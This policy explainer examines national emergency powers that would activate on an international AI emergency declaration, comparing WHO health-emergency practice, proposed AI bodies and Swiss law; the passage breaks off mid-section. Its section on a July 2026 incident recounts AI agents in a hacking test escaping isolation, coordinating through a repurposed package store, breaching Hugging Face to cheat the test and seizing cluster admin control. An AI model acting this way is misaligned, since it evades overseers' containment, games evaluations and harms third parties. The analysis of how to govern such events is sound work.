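# National emergency powers that activate on an international AI emergency declaration

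## What it means to tie emergency powers to an international AI declaration

Emergency powers are legal authorities that a government may use only in a crisis, for instance to close a border, requisition a factory or suspend an ordinary rule. Legislatures usually grant them in advance and let a president or minister decide when a crisis exists. Some laws make that decision depend partly on a finding by an international body. The best-known example is in public health, where the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under the International Health Regulations. Some national health laws refer to that status.

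A state could pass a law now that would give its government emergency powers once an international body or a group of states declares an AI emergency. The government could then order companies to stop large computing runs, limit access to AI models or hand over information. As of December 2026, no state appears to have such a law, and no international body has the power to make such a declaration.

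### The parts of the design

An international AI declaration is a formal finding, by an international body or a group of states, that an AI emergency exists. It must be formal so that companies and courts can tell whether and when it was made. A speech expressing concern or a summit communiqué would not qualify.

The national law contains a standby power and a trigger clause. A standby power is one that a legislature grants in advance for use only when a stated condition is met, and the trigger clause names that condition. The legislature may also require domestic confirmation, meaning that a national authority must make its own finding before the power activates. A minister with the power of confirmation can refuse to follow a declaration but cannot start an emergency without one.

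Three measures could sit behind the trigger. Two of them concern "compute", the usual shorthand for the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, or the models themselves:

- A compute pause is an order to stop some or all large AI training or operation on specified hardware.
- An access restriction limits who may use a model, or which of its functions they may use, while the model keeps running.
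- A reporting duty obliges companies to give an authority specified information within a set time.

A legislature might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a reporting duty than for a pause, because a reporting duty takes some staff time, while a pause could idle data centres worth billions.

Suppose a parliament passes such a law in 2027. Nothing changes for companies that day. Two years later, an international body declares an AI emergency, and the responsible minister confirms it within 48 hours. A regulator then orders the operators of the largest data centres to halt training. The orders lapse after 30 days unless parliament votes to extend them. (The numbers are invented.)

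A permanent ban on, say, training runs above a certain size applies from its first day, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Its supporters have to persuade a majority that the danger is constant, while supporters of a standby power need to persuade a majority only that the danger might arise.

The design also differs from letting officials act on their own judgement, as California's government proposed in November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, state officials could order an immediate halt to a model if they had strong evidence that it was about to cause a catastrophe or might well escape human control. The officials would assess the evidence themselves, and a court would review the order afterwards. Under an international trigger, they would have to wait for someone outside the country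 to declare an emergency. Waiting would delay the response, but it would also stop a government from inventing an emergency to punish a company it dislikes.

### Why a state might want this, and why it might not

One reason to write emergency powers in advance is that legislatures are slow and write emergency law badly in the middle of an emergency. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, draws this lesson from the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days in 2021, but both corrections came after governors had used the powers. The essay argues for restraint and for settling the threshold, scope and duration of AI emergency powers beforehand. It does not argue for an international trigger. The slowness of legislatures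 doesn't justify one by itself either, because it supports standby powers of any kind, including ones that a minister activates.

The other reason for looking abroad is that no state wants to pause alone. A government that halts its own developers takes the whole loss while its rivals carry on, and *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) points out that the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation. If several states pass laws with the same trigger, one declaration activates all of them at about the same time, and each legislature can vote for a pause knowing that its state will not be the only one pausing. This works only to the extent that the states with the compute have joined. A dozen countries with few large data centres could pass identical laws and stop almost no AI development.

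Tying emergency powers to an international declaration raises two serious doubts. First, an international body that the country's voters did not elect, and whose members may include the state's rivals, would trigger coercive powers at home, possibly against companies that have done nothing wrong. Second, the declaration could be wrong or late. Declaring an emergency over an event that turns out not to need emergency measures would cost a great deal of money and make governments slower to act on the next declaration. A late declaration would activate the powers after the damage was done. Requiring domestic confirmation would answer much of the first doubt, and requiring stronger evidence would guard against false alarms, but both would add days and so make late activation more likely.

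### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

A real case makes it easier to judge how many days matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long sequences of actions on computers) broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. No human told them to. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can attack software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead turned an internal store for software packages into a message board, got online through a flaw in that store, and searched Hugging Face for material that would help them cheat on the test.

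The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents using the package store as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Some OpenAI staff |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity crashes the store; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI; the store's vendor learns of the software flaw |
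| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an intrusion in the week of 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A new alert; agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster; staff begin stopping the test | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
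| 21 July | OpenAI admits its role | Everyone |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI locks down the main model's weights, then stops all training and inference on it | OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and independent investigators publish reports | Everyone |

Nobody could have declared an international emergency with legal effect on any of these dates. The UN Secretary-General had no power to do so, and the United States and China did not even agree to set up a channel for AI incidents until September. Hugging Face notified law enforcement agencies, and OpenAI still decided what to switch off.

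Suppose, though, that a competent body had existed. It would have had to choose its day.

On 16 July the body responsible for declaring an emergency would have known what the public knew. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions, and said the company did not know which model was behind it. The company guessed that it was either a hosted model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, but both guesses were wrong. Restricting access to open-weight models that day would have missed the source. It might also have hurt the victim, because Hugging Face was using an open-weight model to analyse the attack after the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its requests. A compute pause on every large developer would have covered the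 agents responsible, which were still working their way into OpenAI's own network. But it is hard to see how anyone could have justified a pause based on a single break-in by an unknown party at a company that had found no tampering with its public models.

A reporting duty would have suited the situation on 16 July much better. An authority could have asked every large developer to search its logs for traffic to Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data.

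20 July is the strongest candidate for the day on which somebody knew enough to justify a declaration. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and OpenAI's server name turned up in Hugging Face's own investigation. Two companies with different interests had matched their records. The public still knew less, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that day, did not identify the developer. A declaration on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed the event and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", would have come eight days after the agents' main attack on Hugging Face ended, with OpenAI already containing them.

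A declaration that late could still have been useful. OpenAI expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, so a pause or restriction could have given time to check other developers' test environments. The declaration could also have put an outside inspector into OpenAI, where staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the affected family of models was shut down, but the company found another version still running on 29 July.

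A stricter body would have waited for independent evidence. The Cato Institute essay would not accept a laboratory's internal warning as sufficient without outside scrutiny. Hugging Face's matching records provided some, but the first proper investigation by outsiders appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's finding, and its scope was narrow. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their review to 7–13 July. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), with the same title as the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents used the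 message board and 700 joined the attack during that week. The investigators' remit did not include the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

There is also a much earlier candidate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders traced the message board to the ExploitGym test. OpenAI now concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. No outside body could have acted on these signals because none had heard of them.

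A reporting duty that activates only after a declaration cannot supply the facts on which the declaration depends. At least part of the duty would have to apply all the time, with the emergency adding shorter deadlines or more detailed questions.

### What exists in December 2026

No treaty appears to give any body the power to declare an AI emergency, and no national statute appears to refer to such a declaration. This is hard to prove, because a cyber or defence law may contain an obscure clause to the contrary. But leaders' statements in November are hard to reconcile with a working mechanism.

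On 23 November, at the end of a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he asked states there only to begin discussions. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), while the summit's text urged investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

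The Paris Call for AI Security, which President Emmanuel Macron's office announced on 9 November, is more relevant because developers that signed it undertook to provide ways of interrupting their models, which a compute pause or an access restriction would need. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. The undertaking also leaves open who may order an interruption.

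In mid-November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor who was still asking whether the text on the US–China incident channel defined an "incident". An analyst told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents.

National proposals are further along but not yet in force. California's recommendations need legislation, and the state cannot currently order the kind of immediate shutdown they describe. On 23 November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk officers and a weaker source than the rest, counted three emergency proposals in California and Congress, none of which was yet law.

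## The international declaration: who could make it, and how the WHO declares one

The closest working model for an international AI declaration is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The WHO has declared several since 2009, governments have tied funding and legal powers to these declarations, and inquiries have examined the mistakes made.

### How the WHO declares an emergency

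The rules come from the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted in 2005. They bind 196 states. The process normally starts with the state where an outbreak occurs. Its officials have 48 hours to assess a worrying event. They ask whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, it must do so regardless of the answers.

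Governments have reasons to keep quiet about an outbreak, because it reduces tourism and exports. The WHO may therefore act on unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them. The government must send a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO learned of Covid-19 this way. On 31 December 2019 its office in China picked up a notice from the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and China answered on 3 January.

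A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so the WHO can declare a PHEIC before an outbreak has done much harm.

The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency after hearing an Emergency Committee of outside experts, whom he or she picks from a standing roster. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state, which may also present its case. The committee only advises. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. The affected state can object but has no veto.

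A single official, the WHO Director-General, can declare a global emergency against the wishes of the country concerned. Under the regulations themselves, the declaration has modest effects. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, for example to screen travellers at airports or to keep borders open. These are not binding and lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A government that goes further and seriously disrupts travel must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. Any stronger effect comes from national laws that refer to a PHEIC.

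The Director-General also ends the emergency, again after hearing the committee. The affected state may propose ending it. Some emergencies have lasted a very long time.

| PHEIC (declared up to the end of 2025) | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 |
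| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 |
| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |

Letting domestic powers run for as long as the international declaration does is risky, because a declaration can last for years. The polio emergency had lasted more than eleven years by the end of 2025, mostly because ending it might have weakened an unfinished vaccination campaign.

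### The "pandemic emergency" level and the states that rejected it

A PHEIC has no intermediate levels, and the same label has covered the 2016 Zika outbreak and Covid-19. Members of the Emergency Committee complained about the lack of levels in January 2020. Two years later the United States proposed a broad package of amendments to the regulations, and other states added theirs, for a total of more than 300 submissions. The Assembly agreed on a much smaller set on 1 June 2024. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, by Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, asks whether the result reflects the lessons of the pandemic or deflects attention from them.

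The amendments add a higher level, the pandemic emergency. In the marked-up text that the Council of the EU circulated, this is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely to and within several states, has overwhelmed health systems, and has caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. It must also require rapid international action across whole governments. Because high risk is enough for the first three conditions, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before health systems are overwhelmed. The Director-General must consider the higher level whenever declaring a PHEIC, but it brings no power to give governments orders.

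The Director-General must now also share with all member states the evidence for declaring or ending a PHEIC and the composition of the Emergency Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. In its *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the World Health Assembly also asked the Director-General to develop a risk assessment method to inform these decisions, with regular review by member states.

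Amendments bind every state that does not reject them in time, and the deadline was 19 July 2025. *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (Aboulenein, 2025) reported that the United States had sent its rejection the day before. The US government objected that the changes expanded the WHO's role in emergencies. Italy and Israel also rejected them. The amendments took effect for most other states on 19 September 2025, three years and eight months after the United States made the first proposal.

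A pandemic emergency therefore has legal standing in France but not in the United States. The same could happen with an AI treaty, and the consequences would be worse because the states most inclined to opt out would probably have most of the largest data centres.

### Late and divided declarations, and how governments reacted

The WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 and declared a PHEIC on 8 August, 138 days later. By then the affected countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails from early June in which WHO officials discussed a declaration. A memo of 10 June warned that affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act, and officials worried about damage to those countries' economies. In July 2015, a panel that the WHO had appointed to review its response, led by Barbara Stocking, found "significant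 and unjustifiable delays".

The Covid-19 declaration came much faster but still divided the experts. When the Emergency Committee met on 22 January 2020, China and a handful of other countries had confirmed fewer than 600 cases. The members split about evenly on whether the outbreak was an emergency. Tedros asked them to return the next day, and they split again. Several thought it was too early to call it an emergency under a system with no intermediate level. The committee met again on 30 January, when there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases and the virus had reached 18 countries besides China. This time the members almost unanimously supported a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day.

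The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in May 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, eight days earlier than it did. But the panel put at least as much blame on governments, most of which did little after the declaration on 30 January, and it called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only after 11 March, when Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time.

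Governments have also ignored the advice that comes with a declaration. Rhymer and Speare (2017) found that during the West African Ebola epidemic, about a third of countries adopted travel measures that exceeded or contradicted the WHO's recommendations. On 31 January 2020, a day after the WHO advised against travel restrictions, the United States announced that it would bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Mullen and colleagues (2020) reviewed the Emergency Committees' statements from 2009 to 2019 and found that the committees had applied the criteria for a PHEIC inconsistently across outbreaks.

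None of these studies can show what governments would have done without a declaration, but together they give little reason to think that a declaration coordinates governments by itself. Some governments do nothing, and others do more than the WHO asks. A trigger clause is meant to prevent inaction by setting the response in advance, but the one large trial of that idea in the WHO's history went badly.

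### The vaccine contracts of 2009

In an influenza pandemic, factories cannot make enough vaccine for every government at once. After the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s, several European governments therefore paid manufacturers to reserve capacity for them. Journalists called these deals "sleeping contracts" because they lay dormant until a pandemic came. Buyers and sellers needed a trigger that neither could dispute, so they chose the WHO's declaration of phase 6, the highest level on its influenza scale. Britain signed such contracts with GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Baxter in 2007, and Germany had one with GSK.

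The influenza scale was separate from the PHEIC and measured only how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Phase 6 meant sustained spread in the communities of at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another.

In April 2009 a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. The WHO declared a PHEIC on 25 April, then raised its pandemic alert to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 on 29 April, where it stayed for six weeks. At the World Health Assembly in May, Britain, Japan and China asked Director-General Margaret Chan to consider severity before moving to phase 6, since most patients had only mild symptoms. The manufacturers had an interest in the move to phase 6. Chan declared phase 6 on 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, and called the pandemic moderate in the same speech.

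The contracts now took effect. Britain's covered up to 132 million doses, or about two for each inhabitant. One dose was enough for most adults, and many people did not want the vaccine. France, which had ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than six million people and cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010. Germany's states negotiated their order down from 50 million to 34 million and later burned much of what they had received. British planners had prepared for as many as 65,000 deaths, but the official count was 457.

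The clause was only partly to blame. Britain had arranged for up to 90 million doses on 15 May, four weeks before phase 6, and ministers in any country would have faced public anger if the virus had turned deadlier and there had been no vaccine. The clause probably fixed the date of the purchase and made it harder for governments to ask, in June, whether they still wanted everything they had reserved in 2007.

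Several inquiries followed. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German politician who led the health committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, alleged that drug companies had pushed the WHO into declaring a false pandemic. The Assembly's report, by the British MP Paul Flynn, concluded in June 2010 that the WHO had vastly overrated the danger and that governments had wasted large sums. It also criticized the WHO for keeping the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. That month, the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on influenza drugs had previously taken money from the drugs' makers.

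The WHO's own review committee, under the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported in May 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance. It faulted the WHO for its secrecy, a needlessly complex phase system and the lack of a consistent measure of severity. In Britain, Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the national response, judged it proportionate and wanted future contracts to be more flexible. GSK's contract, unlike Baxter's, had no break clause.

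It seems most likely that companies had not bought the decision. Flynn produced no proof that they had, and the Fineberg review had far better access to the WHO's files than Flynn did, though some suspicion of the review is fair because the WHO commissioned it. The contracts still did damage, because declaring phase 6 would trigger so much spending that Chan would look as if she served the sellers if she declared it and the buyers if she held back. In 2013 the WHO published new guidance under which governments were to base their measures on national risk assessments instead of the global phase.

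A compute pause would put far more money at stake than the vaccine contracts did. Leading developers, and the governments that depend on them for growth and military advantage, would press the declaring body not to act. Companies and states that had fallen behind would have a motive to press for a declaration, since a pause would stop the leaders from advancing. The body's members would need protection from both kinds of pressure. The body would also have to base its declaration on what a model can do. Reporting how much compute the model used instead could repeat the mistake of Phase 6, which indicated that a virus had spread widely when buyers needed to know whether it was dangerous.

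### The institution that 22 leaders proposed

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal at the United Nations in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. The appeal had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The appeal asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. Its last point asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to break into well-defended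 computer systems without human help.

This appeal is the closest any group of governments has come to proposing a body that could make an international AI declaration, but it falls well short because it proposes only a way to convene states. In WHO terms, it would create the equivalent of the Emergency Committee's first session but not the Director-General's decision. A national legislature could make such a meeting the trigger for its emergency powers, but then a diplomatic invitation would activate coercive powers, and states would become reluctant to send invitations.

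No institution exists to declare an international AI emergency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders' appeal is non-binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. An institution with that power would get its evidence from shared incident reports and, if states agreed to admit inspectors, from verification.

None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) signed the appeal. Their absence matters more than the appeal's missing details, because without the United States and China the institution could convene states that host few of the developers in question. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal on the day of its launch, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), and it remains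 open to other leaders.

*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA has inspectors, and its 35-member board can find a state in breach of its obligations by a vote that no single member can veto. That is encouraging as to evidence, but the agency's record on speed is less encouraging. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, three years after an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The agency took three and a half years to set up after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

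### What Guterres asked for in November

Guterres's own appeal of 23 November for a framework on AI risk within a year is broader and vaguer. He repeated it to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and "credible and independent oversight". In that account he did not ask for a power to declare an emergency.

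An international declaration would nonetheless require common evaluation methods, because states that measure capabilities differently will disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The deadline is ambitious, and someone else will have to meet it because Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, chose a smaller instrument than an international declaration. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some had likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

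Seven weeks later, the two governments had still not said publicly what counted as an incident. Mercer's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the channel a week earlier as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

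Analysts whom VOA interviewed differed widely on what should count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not meet Chan's threshold, but it would meet Triolo's, at least if the victim had been in China. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident touching nuclear command systems.

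The main reason to have the channel is to distinguish accidents from attacks. The Straits Times reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how either government would assure the other that a runaway agent inside its infrastructure was not a deliberate operation. A private warning suits that purpose but is a poor basis for a trigger clause, because a message between two governments is neither public nor a formal finding, and a company in a third country could not know that it had been sent.

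The November talks in Shenzhen did not make the channel more formal. After the leaders met on 19 November, the Chinese side reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* noted no major breakthrough. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) does not report what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would start or how the guardrails would apply.

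The most specific result concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent as saying that both presidents agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding does not cover an accident at a commercial laboratory.

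The United States and China can currently declare an emergency jointly only if their two presidents agree to do so on the spot. Either can block a joint statement by staying silent. Each would rely on what its own companies told it, and each has a motive to hide an accident that reveals how advanced or careless its laboratories are. The United States had tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support.

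Their advantage is speed, because two governments with a working line of communication and an agreed definition could issue a joint declaration within hours. It would cover the home states of most leading developers. If the "joint guardrails" ever include a public procedure for declaring an emergency, a third country would have good reason to refer to it in its own law, although its emergency powers would then depend on the judgement of two governments over which it has no influence.

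### The UN scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could judge the evidence for a declaration. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. It assesses risks and writes an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Every state can discuss that evidence at the separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

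In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the risk of losing control of AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief covered the Hugging Face attack in detail. The brief came out as the General Assembly opened, more than two months after the attack became public, which is quick for a UN panel but far too slow for an emergency.

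The panel also has no right to demand logs or enter a laboratory. Guterres encouraged outside experts, including those at AI companies, to engage with it, so it depends on what they choose to share. A case from Australia suggests how much can stay hidden. According to Mercer, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the government's Medicare statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September, at least twelve weeks after it happened.

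The panel is hard to block for the same reason that it lacks power. Its scientists serve in a personal capacity, and no government can veto a brief. This makes it a plausible counterpart to the WHO's Emergency Committee, advising another body that makes the decision. States could ask it to keep a small standing group for urgent assessments, with secure access to company data. Giving the whole panel the power to declare an emergency would probably damage it, because governments that now tolerate scientific advice would start to fight over appointments.

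### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only candidate that can already bind states. Under the UN Charter, it can determine that a situation threatens international peace and then order all member states to act, and the Charter does not limit this power to wars. In September 2014, the Council found that the Ebola outbreak was a threat to international peace and security, 41 days after the WHO declared it a PHEIC. The Council could make the same finding about an AI event, and a national law could treat that finding as a declaration of an AI emergency, although it would not be one in name.

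A resolution of this kind needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council can act very fast when the five agree, as in August 1990, when it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. Disagreement among them can delay even a text that asks for little by months. The Council did not adopt a resolution on Covid-19 until 1 July 2020, five months after the WHO declared a PHEIC, because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO.

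The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI systems on 23 September 2026, chaired by the French foreign minister. France argued that the Council should address the subject because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, reports that the two leading AI powers took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

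A government that holds that view and can veto resolutions is unlikely to let the Security Council declare an emergency over an American company. The Council also has no AI investigators of its own, so it would rely on what members, the Secretary-General or the scientific panel brought to it. It might declare an emergency if a non-state group used AI in an attack, because all five permanent members could see themselves as potential victims. A law that accepted only a Security Council finding would be easy to defend against the charge of yielding to foreigners, but it would almost never activate.

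### A treaty body with capability thresholds

The remaining candidate is a body that states would create by treaty for this purpose. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and proposed their own treaty. It would set a compute threshold above which developers need rigorous oversight. An international network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models and could pause development if it found a particular model's risk unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would instead prohibit all training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Today's leading models are trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the draft amounts to a standing ban and would not depend on an emergency.

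Thresholds would let a body act before anyone was harmed, and would make it harder for the body to give in to the kind of pressure Chan faced in 2009. Inspectors can measure compute fairly easily if they can see the data centres, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. Capability is closer to what governments care about but much harder to establish. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, developers may avoid running tests whose results would stop them, and the test itself can go wrong, as OpenAI's run of ExploitGym did.

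The body could obtain good evidence if its members accepted audits and the constant reporting duty that the Hugging Face case calls for. Once it had test results, it could decide in days. The text of the agreement would determine whether anyone could block a declaration, and the WHO's example suggests giving the decision to one official or a small board whom no single state can overrule. States would be more likely to accept that if, as under the health regulations, the declaration imposed no obligations by itself and each legislature chose which powers it would activate.

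An international body to declare AI emergencies would take years to create. The health amendments took more than three and a half years, even among states that already belonged to the WHO, already accepted its emergency procedure and had just lived through a pandemic. An AI treaty would start without any of that. A legislature that wants a trigger clause in 2027 will therefore have to refer to a body that does not yet exist, or settle for a joint declaration by a named group of states.

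## Health laws that refer to a WHO emergency declaration

Several legislatures have already faced the drafting problem that an AI trigger clause would raise, because their health laws refer to WHO emergency declarations. These laws differ in how much depends on the declaration. Under all the laws described here, a national authority, not the WHO's Director-General, decides whether to take measures such as closing a school or confining a traveller, and in most cases it must also find a danger within the country.

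### Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Controlling Communicable Human Diseases* (2012), or Epidemics Act, contains the clearest trigger clause. The act provides for three levels of alarm. In ordinary times the 26 cantons run disease control. In a "special situation" the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, may order measures itself after consulting the cantons. In an "extraordinary situation" it may order whatever measures the country needs.

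Under Article 6, a special situation can arise in two ways. The first is that the ordinary authorities cannot control an outbreak and there is also a high risk of infection, a special risk to public health, or serious consequences for the economy or other areas of life. The second is that the WHO has announced a PHEIC that poses a risk to public health in Switzerland.

Under the WHO route, the Federal Council therefore does not have to show that the cantons cannot cope. This matters most at the start, when a disease is still abroad and no canton has yet had to deal with it. The Council must still establish a risk to Switzerland, but Article 6 sets no minimum size for that risk and no deadline or procedure for assessing it.

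According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health, a PHEIC does not automatically lead to a special situation under the current Act. That also depends on the risk to Switzerland and on the Federal Council's choice, since under the Act the Council "may" order measures. It is less clear whether a special situation can exist before the Council acts. Under Article 6, one "arises" when the conditions hold, which could mean that no announcement is necessary. This has mattered little in health policy because nobody has to obey anything until the Council issues an order. A formal announcement would be much better in an AI law, because companies would need to know the hour from which a compute pause could apply to them.

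A special situation opens four groups of powers:

- The Federal Council may order measures against individuals. The Act's list of these includes medical monitoring, quarantine, isolation, compulsory examination and bans on working.
- It may order measures for the whole population, such as banning events, closing schools and businesses, or restricting access to buildings and areas.
- It may require doctors and other health workers to help.
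- It may make vaccination mandatory for people at high risk, people with particular exposure to infection and people in certain activities.

Measures against individuals are lawful only if milder ones would not be enough and the person poses a serious risk to others.

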